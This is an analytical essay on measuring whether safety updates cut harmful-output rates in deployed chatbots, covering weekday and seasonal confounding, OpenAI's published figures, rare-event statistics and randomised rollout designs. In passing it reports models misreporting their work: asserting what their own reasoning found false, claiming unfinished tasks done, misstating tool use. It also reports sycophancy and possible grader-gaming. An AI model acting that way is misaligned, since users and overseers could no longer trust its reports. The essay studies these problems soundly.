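None of these sources measures harm by weekday, and the closest studies of harmful chats report results by month. *WildChat (2024)*, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, charts the toxicity of user and chatbot turns by month. *Illusions of Intimacy (2025)* does the same for conversations between users and companion chatbots. OpenAI publishes weekly rates for ChatGPT, which average out any difference between days. Without a published daily breakdown, the size of the weekday bias in harmful-output rates remains unmeasured.

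There is reason to expect some weekly cycle in harmful outputs. *Illusions of Intimacy* found that users were far more likely than chatbots to introduce harmful content first, and that the chatbots tended to follow. If users usually start it, the rate of harmful outputs will depend heavily on who is using the assistant and what they want, which may vary over the week.

Anthropic's shares give a rough idea of the cycle's possible size. If a personal conversation were three times as likely as any other to contain a harmful output, raising the personal share from 35% to 50% would raise the overall rate of harmful outputs by about 17%. Comparing Wednesday 10 to Sunday 14 June with Monday 15 to Friday 19 June would then show a false reduction of about 5%, even after dividing by traffic. Comparing all of June 1–14 with June 15–30 would give an error of about 0.5%.

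If every harmful output came from a personal conversation, the weekend rate would be at most 43% higher than the weekday rate, because the share of personal conversations rises from 35% on weekdays to 50% at weekends, a factor of 1.43. This shift alone can't explain the 50% gap between the rates in the June example. Personal conversations would also have to be riskier at weekends, which is possible if more of them concern emotional support.

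The rates of some other harms could fall at weekends. For example, the rate of requests for malicious code would fall by up to 23% if they came only from non-personal traffic. A total over all harms could then look flat while its components moved in opposite directions, which is another reason to analyse each category separately.

Measuring the weekly cycle takes a large sample. The GPT-5.4 data that Williams and colleagues graded would contain about 440 conversations flagged for harassment. If 22% of the sample came from weekends and the weekend rate was 17% higher than the weekday rate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would typically run from 0.94 to 1.45. The roughly 26 conversations flagged for unsafe assistance with self-harm would be far too few to measure a cycle. A company that grades its whole log could collect enough data in a few weeks.

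### Whether the model itself varies

So far we have assumed that the chance of harm for each type of request, h_k, is the same every day, but it might vary with load. On busy days, a provider could send some requests to a compressed version of the model or shorten the prompts, and the answers might get worse.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics question to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 and averaged each group of ten. They then looked for cycles in the averages using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths. They found six significant peaks, which they interpret as a daily rhythm that changes over the week. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the averages to these peaks.

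The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so about four should pass by chance, and six did. Tschisgale and Wulff had predicted a peak near 24 hours, with side peaks at about 21 and 28 hours. The peak predicted at 28 hours appeared at 30.9 hours, and the 24-hour peak did not appear. They later attributed its absence to a daily rhythm that varies over the week.

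The scores also seem to vary no more than chance predicts. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers should have a standard deviation of about 0.082 even if the model never changes. The published peak heights and the 20% figure together imply that the averages' actual standard deviation was about 0.083, so a real cycle in the model's accuracy could explain very little of the variation.

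*Agents of Discovery (2025)* describes a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 repeated one task over five days that included a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its average results were fairly stable. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the paper treats as normal fluctuation.

Neither test measured harmful outputs, and load could affect a safety filter differently from how it affects answers to physics questions. A developer could check for a weekly cycle in harmful outputs by sending the same set of risky prompts every day for several weeks. If the model had a regular weekly cycle, same-weekday strata would cancel it, but a traffic offset would not.

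### Whose Saturday

When a day starts and ends in a log depends on the log's time zone. Nixon and colleagues report traffic patterns in UTC, while Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, define their study period in Beijing time, eight hours ahead. In June, Saturday in UTC begins at 5 p.m. on Friday in California.

If all the users in the June example lived in California and spread their requests evenly over the day, a UTC log would show about 53 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns on Saturday, 60 on Sunday and 44 on Monday. By local date, the rates are 60, 60 and 40. In UTC, the weekend increase looks smaller and seems to extend into Monday.

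Grouping logs by UTC day does not bias a same-weekday comparison, because every UTC Saturday contains the same mixture of local Friday evening and local Saturday. But it does mean that separate estimates for weekdays and weekends each include some use from the other. The day of the update can also include outputs from both versions. A switch at 10 a.m. in California on 15 June happens at 17:00 UTC, so that UTC day contains 17 hours without the update and seven with it. Recording which version produced each output makes it possible to separate them.

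Countries also have different weekends. Anthropic's chart of personal use marks Saturday and Sunday as the weekend, but in Egypt and Saudi Arabia it is Friday and Saturday. A global log therefore mixes different weekly cycles, and their combined effect cancels in a before-and-after comparison only if each country's share of the traffic stays constant.

Suppose users with a Friday–Saturday weekend have the same weekday and weekend rates as everyone else, but grow from 5% to 10% of traffic between the first and second halves of June. The Friday rate would rise from 41 to 42 per 100,000 and the Sunday rate would fall from 59 to 58, with no change in anyone's behaviour. The two changes nearly cancel in an estimate for the whole week, but an analyst who looked only at Fridays would see a false increase of 2.4%.

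### School terms and dates that do not repeat weekly

Same-weekday referents cannot remove changes in the mix of conversations that are tied to particular dates rather than to days of the week. On Copilot, relationship conversations spiked on Valentine's Day 2025, a Friday, but not on the other Fridays that February. Tax questions to Claude in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May, stayed about as common the next day, and then dropped sharply. An analyst can exclude these dates, as with public holidays.

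School terms are harder to exclude because they last for months. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that science and language learning declined on Copilot in the summer while entertainment rose. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Economic Index, reports that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Winter breaks in some countries explain part of the fall. New users with more casual interests also joined around that time, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

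A mid-June update could coincide with the end of term for many students. As an extreme case, suppose that coursework requests never lead to harmful outputs, that they fall from 19% to 12% of all requests on the day of the update, and that all other kinds of request grow in proportion. The harmful-output rate would rise by 8.6% with no change in the model, and a real 10% reduction would look like a 2% reduction. The actual change would be more gradual, since schools finish on different dates, but every Monday after the update would still have fewer students than the Mondays before it.

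## Published before-and-after figures for deployed models

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. The update trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and point people towards professional help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired responses fell by an estimated 65% to 80% after the update, depending on the topic. A shift in traffic mix that can hide most of a 10% reduction matters much less when the reduction is this large.

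### Three measurements of one update

OpenAI counts a reply as an undesired response if it does not fully comply with the company's written guidelines for sensitive conversations, even if it is not dangerous. OpenAI looked for such replies in production traffic, automated tests and clinicians' ratings.

| Topic | Fall in production traffic | Failures in automated tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
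|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8% (a fall of 89%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% (a fall of 61%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | About 80% | 50% to 3% (a fall of 94%) | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings compare the updated model with GPT-4o, whereas the production figures compare it with the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025. Because the baselines differ, the clinicians' 39% cannot be used to check the production figure of 65%. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses, so the labels depend partly on individual judgement.

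The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built tests of this kind around cases that its existing models handled badly, and error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Choosing prompts this way can exaggerate an improvement. If two models each fail independently on 10% of prompts, then on a test made only of the first model's failures, the second would fail 10% of the time and look 90% better, although the two are equally safe.

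The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In the addendum, failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on one set of self-harm prompts (a 47% reduction) and from 19.5% to 11.0% on another (44%), compared with a 61% reduction in the report that OpenAI published the same day. Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the day of the week and the season can't explain the improvement. The tests are good evidence that the model improved, but they don't reliably measure how much the failure rate fell for users.

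Only the production figures measure the responses users received, and the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 10, 30 and 50 such messages, respectively, and the model would answer many of them well. At the estimated rate, ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in June 2025 would have included about 260,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the precision of the production figures depends mainly on how many relevant messages OpenAI found and graded.

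OpenAI did not publish that number, confidence intervals, or the dates of the periods it compared, and it did not say whether it adjusted for weekday or season. The 65% fall for mental health refers to challenging conversations on that topic, but the denominator for the 80% fall for emotional reliance is unclear. It could be either conversations that show reliance or all traffic.

### Whether the calendar could explain the fall

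A weekday imbalance could not plausibly produce a fall this large. If each period lasted at least a week, the worst case would be a nine-day period before the update, running from a Saturday to a Sunday, and a 12-day period after it, running from a Monday to a Friday. With the traffic in the June example, weekends would supply 36% of outputs in the first period and 12% in the second. A weekend rate 1.5 times the weekday rate would then create a false fall of 10%. The weekend rate would have to be about 230 times the weekday rate to create a false fall of 65%, and no weekend rate could create one of 80%.

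A trend could bias the figures more, because the two periods may have been several weeks apart. If the earlier one ran from 15 August to 2 October and the later one from 3 to 27 October, their midpoints would be just over five weeks apart. A background decline of 2% a week would then appear as a 10% reduction even if the change had no effect. A trend would explain the whole reduction only if the rate fell by 18% every week for the 65% figure, or by 26% for the 80% figure.

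Schools also reopened during those weeks. If the rate of undesired responses was calculated over all traffic, extra homework requests would have diluted it. A rise in coursework from 12% to 19% of outputs, the reverse of the winter change on Claude, would lower the rate by 8% if coursework never produced such responses. Combined with the 2% weekly decline, this would produce a false fall of 17%, so a measured reduction of 65% would correspond to a true reduction of 58%. These errors would exceed the effect of an update that cut the rate by 10%.

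### What else changed around 3 October

Other changes to ChatGPT are harder to rule out than calendar effects. On 28 September, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had started testing a router that could switch individual sensitive messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the router on 3 October so that sensitive conversations that began on a non-reasoning model, or on the automatic setting, would go to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model.

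The two periods therefore differ in the model and in which model received the hardest conversations. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the fall in the mental health figure to the GPT-5 update, but the fall in the self-harm figure to both the new model and additional safeguards.

Same-weekday strata would not separate these changes. The update came on Friday 3 October, so monthly strata for October would include only two dates without it, Wednesday 1 and Thursday 2 October. A 28-day block from 19 September to 16 October would give every weekday two dates without the update and two with it, but the first half would include the first tests of the router.

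The 80% fall also depends on the choice of baseline. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reports that OpenAI was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" around 15 August, the date of the baseline version. If the warmer tone encouraged emotional reliance, part of the fall may have reversed a recent increase. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but sycophancy and emotional reliance are different problems.

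A change in the grader could produce the entire effect. Suppose 3 outputs in 100,000 are truly undesired and the grader wrongly flags another 20. If a revised grader wrongly flags only 5, the measured rate falls 65%, from 23 to 8 per 100,000, with no change in the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI revised its graders between the periods, but it did not say it kept them fixed. It does warn that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

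OpenAI also used the same guidelines to train the model and to judge it. A model could learn to satisfy a grader, for example by mentioning a hotline, without helping the user much more. The clinicians' preference for the new model over GPT-4o makes this less likely to explain all of the measured improvement. A large improvement seems probable, but the published evidence does not establish that it was 65% rather than, say, 45%.

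### Production rates for four releases

Williams and colleagues describe changes in production rates in much more detail. They studied the GPT-5 series' Thinking models, which reason before they answer, so their rates do not directly test the October claim about GPT-5 Instant. Of their 20 categories of undesired behaviour, the nine below concern disallowed content. Rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

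| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
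| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Newer models did not have consistently lower rates. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, assistance with non-violent wrongdoing fell by 63%, while the rate for hate more than tripled. The median change between adjacent releases was a factor of 1.5, up or down. None of the 27 changes was a fall as large as 65%. The largest fall was 60%, for extremism between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it involved only a handful of flagged outputs. The October figures would be exceptional among these changes, but OpenAI designed that update specifically for the categories in which it reported the falls.

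Emotional reliance rose from 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 32.1 for GPT-5.4. With about 25 and 225 flagged outputs, an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It means that a developer cannot assume a reduction in one release will carry over to later ones. It is not evidence that the October improvement wore off, because that improvement was in a different kind of model.

Misleading behaviour was more common than most disallowed content. For GPT-5.4, the graders flagged 322.3 turns per 100,000 for presenting as fact something that the model's own reasoning indicated was untrue, and 259.1 for claiming to have finished work that it had not finished. The rate of false statements about tools more than tripled, from 65.0 for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4.

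### Variation within one deployment

Many of these changes are no larger than the variation in weekly rates while one model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared the two, excluding weeks with less than half the usual sample, and found that the median variation was greater within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between deployments, so the largest changes are more likely to be due to the new model.

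The small size of the weekly samples probably explains part of this pattern. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or roughly 14,400 a week if they are evenly spread. At 32 harassment flags per 100,000 conversations, a week would contain fewer than five. Two such weeks would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 by chance alone. The full samples for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 contain about 64 and 141 harassment flags, so chance would typically change their ratio by a factor of only 1.1.

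The more frequent categories are a fairer test. At 250 flags per 100,000, chance would typically make two weeks differ by a factor of about 1.2, so larger changes would be easier to recognise.

OpenAI's adjustments, including those to system prompts, may explain some of the remaining variation. On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a response at its Standard and Light settings, and accidentally did the same at the Extended setting. A weekly series for GPT-5.2 therefore covers at least two configurations of the model. Treating all its variation as background noise would overstate how much the rate varies when OpenAI changes nothing.

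### What the sampling windows contain

The samples cover different times of year.

| Release | Sampling window | Events that could affect the rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | Return to school; change in routing on 3 October |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | Thanksgiving in the United States |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | Christmas and New Year; shorter thinking time |
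| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | Retirement of GPT-5.1 on 11 March |

With the June example's traffic and rates, weekday imbalance would change the average rate in any of the four windows by less than 1%. GPT-5.1's window is exactly four weeks long. GPT-5.4's window, specified in advance, runs from 7 to 21 days after release. That is two weeks, plus an extra Thursday if the researchers counted both end dates in full. The other two windows are long enough that a few extra days make little difference.

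Holidays matter more. If the eight weekdays from 24 December to 2 January had the same traffic and harmful-output rate as weekend days, GPT-5.2's average rate would be about 6% higher than in an ordinary period. A comparison with GPT-5.4 in March would then show a false reduction of about 6%, even though the GPT-5.4 window covers whole weeks.

Changes in routing and available models also moved users between samples. Before 3 October, the router sent some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead could lower the self-harm rate in the GPT-5 Thinking sample even if the Thinking model responded no differently. In March, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 the day before the GPT-5.4 window opened, and existing GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations continued on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The GPT-5.4 sample may therefore include people who had chosen to stay on an older model.

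Starting on day 7 is a sensible way to avoid the first rush of people testing a new model's limits. But GPT-5.1's window opened on 12 November, when OpenAI published its system card (the safety report accompanying a release), so its sample probably includes some of that rush. Using the same delay for every release would make the comparison more consistent.

### How little rare events reveal

Self-harm shows how quickly precision disappears when events are rare. The rate was 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4, an apparent fall of 26%. With about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, those rates correspond to roughly 10 and 26 flagged outputs. For two independent counts a and b, an approximate 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the rate ratio by

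exp[1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)]

With a = 10 and b = 26, this factor is 2.1. The rate ratio is 0.74, so its interval runs from about 0.36 to 1.53, meaning the true rate could have fallen by nearly two-thirds or risen by half. A comparison with samples of this size would fail to detect even a real 65% fall roughly four times in ten.

Splitting the data by day of the week makes the estimates even less certain. If 22% of the flagged outputs came from weekends, GPT-5.2 would have about two weekend cases and GPT-5.4 about six. The uncertainty factor for a separate weekend estimate would be about five. More careful referent selection would not help, because the sample contains too few cases.

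A developer would need about 30 million graded outputs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from a rate of 5 per 100,000. For sexual content, at GPT-5.2's rate of 88.7 per 100,000, about 1.7 million would be enough. Both figures assume that the counts vary only by chance, so daily disturbances and repeated harmful outputs from the same users would increase the number of outputs needed.

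These samples may be too small to measure the rarest categories. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same study, that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. A single flagged output in 200,000 conversations gives that rate, so the published GPT-5 rate for extremism, 0.1 per 100,000, must involve weighting or a different sample. The apparent 18-fold rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 deserves little confidence.

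Small counts also limit what developers can conclude from live A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns of wide error bars because the events are rare and the tests small. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 Instant, though with low confidence. It still appeared better than the August version.

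Finding no increase is similarly weak evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable self-harm responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes the same discrepancy for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no counts for either model's experiments. If each version had produced 5 flagged responses among 100,000 graded outputs, the interval for the rate ratio would run from 0.29 to 3.5, which does not rule out a tripling of the rate.

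### When graders and definitions change

Comparing figures from separate publications can be more misleading than comparing two seasons. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassing outputs per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on replaying earlier conversations with the new model. Comparing the two figures gives an apparent 86% reduction. The same comparison for disallowed mental-health responses gives an apparent increase of nearly fourfold, from 5.2 to about 20 per 100,000.

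Neither comparison is reliable. OpenAI had changed its simulation pipeline too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's production rates. When it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same pipeline, it forecast about the same overall amount of disallowed content from both, but about 40% fewer disallowed mental-health responses from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference in harassment could have arisen between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the published figures cannot separate it from the effect of the change in measurement.

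Category definitions also change. In its tests with challenging prompts, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category because they overlapped. If it did the same with GPT-5.4's production rates, the combined rate could be from 63.4 to 102.4 per 100,000, depending on how many outputs belonged to both categories. A developer who compared the combined rate with the old harassment rate could report an increase even if the model had not changed.

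The unit of analysis can also change. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply in a conversation, but the longer mental-health tests it introduced with GPT-5.3 Instant grade every reply. A ten-reply conversation whose only harmful reply is in the middle has no failures under the first method and a 10% failure rate under the second.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe-response performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% on internal tests, but it gives no production rates before and after the update. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, an increase from 60% to 90% would cut unsafe responses by 75%, while an increase from 40% to 60% would cut them by 33%. Readers therefore need the starting share to convert the improvement into a harmful-output rate ratio.

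A developer can prevent much of this confusion by keeping a sample of outputs from before each update and grading it again whenever the grader or the definition changes. The same grader and definition then apply to the old and new outputs, even if the resulting rates differ from those the developer first published.

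## Randomised rollouts, comparison series and replayed conversations

Grading old and new outputs with the same grader keeps the measurement constant, but users and their requests can still change between the two periods. Running both versions at the same time is the most reliable way to avoid this problem.

### Assigning users at random

In an A/B test, a developer assigns users at random to the old version or the new one. Let n₀ₜ and n₁ₜ be the outputs examined on day t from the old and new versions, and Y₀ₜ and Y₁ₜ the harmful ones among them. The count model can then have a separate level, αₜ, for every day:

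expected Y₀ₜ = n₀ₜ · exp(αₜ) and expected Y₁ₜ = n₁ₜ · exp(αₜ + β)

The level αₜ covers everything that affects both groups on that day, including the weekday, the season and the news. It cancels when the analyst divides one group's rate by the other's. In case-crossover terms, each day is a stratum that contains outputs both with and without the update.

In the earlier example of a jailbreak that quadrupled harmful outputs on 20 June, both groups would get a similar share of the extra outputs, so the surge would not make a useless update look harmful. With 25 flagged outputs a day over four weeks and a true rate ratio of 0.90, an even split between the groups gives a typical 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.05. This is as precise as a before-and-after comparison over the same four weeks with no trend term, and much more precise than one that allows for a trend.

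The analyst should still compare the groups day by day, because the share of users on the new version often changes during a test. Suppose an update with no effect goes to 10% of the June example's traffic from Monday to Friday and 50% at the weekend. Most of the new version's outputs then come from the riskier weekend. Pooling the week gives rates of 51.7 per 100,000 for the new version and 42.7 for the old, a false increase of 21%. Comparing the groups within each day gives a ratio of 1.

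### Why the tests run for whole weeks

Since the weekday cycle cancels within each day, a two-day test can give an unbiased estimate for those two days, but that estimate may not hold for the rest of the week. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) reports cases in which a change had a different effect at weekends. In the earlier example of an update that works only on weekdays, a Monday-to-Friday test would show a 10% reduction, but the reduction over a full week is 7%. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which draws on tests at YouTube, reports that it is common practice to run every test for at least a full week for this reason.

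Users also adapt to changes, and *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) distinguishes novelty effects, which fade as they do so, from primacy effects, which grow. One week of data cannot reliably separate either effect from differences between days of the week. If a test of a filter starts on a Monday and the benefit disappears on Saturday, the benefit may be fading as users adapt, or the filter may not work at weekends. Data from the second Monday would help to distinguish these explanations.

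Some developers use much shorter tests. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of A/B tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, each lasting about 48 hours. The researchers excluded candidate system prompts that did worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy, then chose the one that most increased the share of users who returned the next day. The winners' measured gains added up to 29.4%. After correcting for the way chance inflates the winners' results, the researchers estimated a gain of 13.2%. A developer who tests several safety prompts and reports only the best result will overstate the improvement for the same reason.

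Random assignment also cannot reveal an effect on an outcome that nobody measures. Before releasing the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran a small A/B test and looked at users' ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. People often enjoy flattery, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. Next-day retention has a similar weakness for a mental-health chatbot such as Ash, since users may return because they have become too dependent on it. Zhu and colleagues defend the measure with evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more.

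OpenAI has since measured harmful responses directly in some A/B tests. Most of the results for GPT-5.1 were too uncertain to be very useful, but OpenAI reports with high statistical confidence that GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done slightly worse in the offline tests, which use unusually difficult conversations.

### Retries, spillover and users without the safeguard

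A developer can randomise conversations instead of users. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports that most experiments on Khanmigo, a tutoring assistant, do this to get more independent data points. One student may therefore use the old version in one conversation and the new version in the next.

Randomising by conversation is risky for a safety update because people retry refused requests. Suppose the old version complies with half of all harmful requests and the new version with 40%, and everyone who is refused tries once more in a new conversation. Randomising by conversation would show a 20% reduction. But if everyone had the new version, harmful outputs per user would fall from 0.75 to 0.64, a 15% reduction, because the stricter version leads to more retries. Randomising by user gives the correct 15% if the developer counts harmful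 outputs per assigned user. Dividing by the number of attempts would again give 20%.

Users can also affect one another. Someone on the old version may post a jailbreak that people on the new version then try, or someone refused by the new version may ask a friend to submit the request. Random assignment by user does not remove this spillover, which seems likely to be small for most requests.

The more serious objection is ethical. Two weeks of the June example would contain 56,800 harmful outputs without the update. If the update prevents 10% of them, keeping half the users on the old version allows 2,840 harmful outputs that the update would have prevented, while keeping 5% on it allows 284. With every output graded and only chance variation, the 95% interval for the rate ratio would be about 0.88 to 0.92 with half the users on the old version and 0.87 to 0.93 with 5%. A large developer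 therefore has little reason to withhold a safeguard from half its users.

Even a small holdout is hard to justify once there is good evidence that an update prevents serious harm. Before then, nobody knows which group is worse off. The GPT-4o update, for example, made the model worse, so the users left on the old version were better off.

### Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

Some updates reach one region or type of user first. The groups may have different harmful-output rates, but the developer can compare how much each rate changes. This method is called difference-in-differences. Let T₀ and T₁ be the updated group's rates before and after the update, and C₀ and C₁ the comparison group's rates in the same periods:

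rate ratio = (T₁ / T₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

If the updated group's rate falls from 40 to 32.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns while the comparison group's falls from 50 to 45, the ratio is 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.90. The updated group's rate fell 19%, but about half of that fall would have happened without the update.

With daily data, the corresponding count model is

expected Y_gt = n_gt · exp(a_g + d_t + βx_gt)

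where a_g is a fixed level for group g, d_t is a shared level for day t, and x_gt is 1 when group g has the update. The day levels absorb any cycle or trend that affects both groups in proportion. A model of one group could not include them, because they would absorb the update as well.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update the two rates would have changed by the same percentage. Suppose the comparison group's rate falls from 20 to 18 while the updated group's falls from 40 to 36. Both rates fell by 10%, so the formula gives no effect. An analyst who instead assumed equal absolute changes would predict 38 for the updated group and conclude that the update had worked.

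School holidays could easily break the assumption if they began earlier in one region than in the other. Different weekends are easier to handle, because the analyst can compare whole weeks or give each group its own weekday terms.

Another option is to compare the harm being studied with one that the update should not affect, but the result can depend on which harm is chosen for comparison. Self-harm fell 26% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which becomes a 35% reduction relative to harassment and a 16% increase relative to violent wrongdoing. Neither is a proper comparison, because a new model can affect all three categories. A product that did not get the update is usually a better choice, provided its users and requests are similar.

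A comparison group also adds its own chance variation. With 25 flagged outputs a day split evenly between two groups, two weeks of data on each side of the update typically give an interval of 0.67 to 1.22. This is barely narrower than the interval from fitting a trend to a single group, although a comparison group can account for sudden or irregular changes that a straight line would miss.

When several groups get a permanent update on different dates, those that already have it can be misleading comparisons. Suppose the update cuts group A's harm rate by 10% at first and by 20% once the developer has tuned it. Group B then gets the update, and its rate falls by 10% while group A's falls by a further 11%, from 90% to 80% of its original level. Comparing B with A would suggest that the update slightly increased harm. Groups still waiting for the update make better comparisons, and choosing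 the order at random prevents the developer from starting with the safest users.

Some staged rollouts, like that of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, are too quick for measuring an update's effect. A developer who wants to measure it has to plan a longer gap between groups.

### The case-time-control design

Epidemiologists correct for trends with a related method, the case-time-control design, which Suissa introduced in 1995. Researchers add controls, people who did not have the event. *Core Concepts* explains that they assign each control the event date of a matched case. If a drug is becoming more popular, the controls will also be more likely to take it on the later date than on the earlier one, and researchers express that change as a trend odds ratio. Dividing the case-crossover odds ratio by the trend odds ratio removes the trend, provided exposure changed equally among cases and controls.

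*Evaluation of the risk of cardiovascular events with clarithromycin* uses this design with a conditional logistic regression, where the drug's effect is the interaction between case status and time period. Difference-in-differences also compares the change in one group with the change in another. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a variant whose controls are people who will have the event later, since they may resemble the cases more closely.

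Applied to the log of a single permanent update, with harmful outputs as cases and harmless ones as controls, the design gives the same estimate as the traffic offset. On the Mondays in the June example, harmful outputs are 1.35 times as numerous after the switch as before it, and harmless ones about 1.5 times as numerous. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the estimate of 0.90.

The case-time-control design would correct for a trend in exposure, such as growing traffic, but not for a trend in harm, such as a falling risk per request. The trend in harm is usually the harder problem for safety updates. To correct for it, the developer needs data on harmful outputs to users who did not get the update.

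### Switching an update on and off

In a switchback experiment, a developer turns a change on and off for the whole system at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing rule. Applying the rule to only some drivers would also affect the others, because they compete for the same passengers, so the company switches the rule on and off for the whole city.

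A switchback makes a permanent exposure intermittent, which suits case-crossover analysis. The toxic algae in Florida studied in *Brevetoxins and emergency department visits among children* are an example of an intermittent exposure. If a developer turns an update on for two randomly chosen Mondays out of four, and does the same for each of the other days of the week, every same-weekday stratum contains days with and without the update.

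The random schedule also reduces the error caused by trends. The 2% weekly fall made a useless permanent update look about 4% effective. Under the random schedule, the same fall would typically cause an error of about one percentage point in either direction, and the error would average zero over all possible schedules. Because exposure now varies within weeks, the analyst can also adjust for each week's average level, which doesn't work for a permanent update.

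The main difficulty is carryover, where the setting on one day affects outcomes on later days. The case-crossover design has the same weakness. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces formal discussion of carryover to Cochran in 1939.

Suppose users would get 100 harmful outputs a day without a filter. The filter blocks 10% of harmful requests, and half of the people it blocks try once more the next day. If the filter is always on, new requests produce 90 harmful outputs a day and retries produce 4.5, a true reduction of 5.5%. In a switchback where a coin toss each morning sets the filter on or off, however, some people blocked on an "on" day succeed when they retry on an "off" day. The daily averages are 92.25 with the filter and 102.5 without it, an apparent reduction of 10%. Using only days that had the same setting as the day before gives the correct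 ratio, 94.5 to 100, but discards about half the data.

Bojinov and colleagues use a general form of this approach. If carryover lasts m periods, their estimator uses only outcomes that follow m periods with the same setting. Tossing the coin too often leaves few such outcomes, and tossing it too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Under their assumptions, the best schedule is to toss a fair coin every m periods, except for blocks of 2m periods at the start and end. For a 12-day test with two days of carryover, the developer would toss the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9.

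Four tosses allow only 16 schedules, so a test that measures how unusual the result is among all possible schedules could not give a p-value below 1/16, or about 6%, even if the developer graded millions of outputs. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) likewise warns that these experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments.

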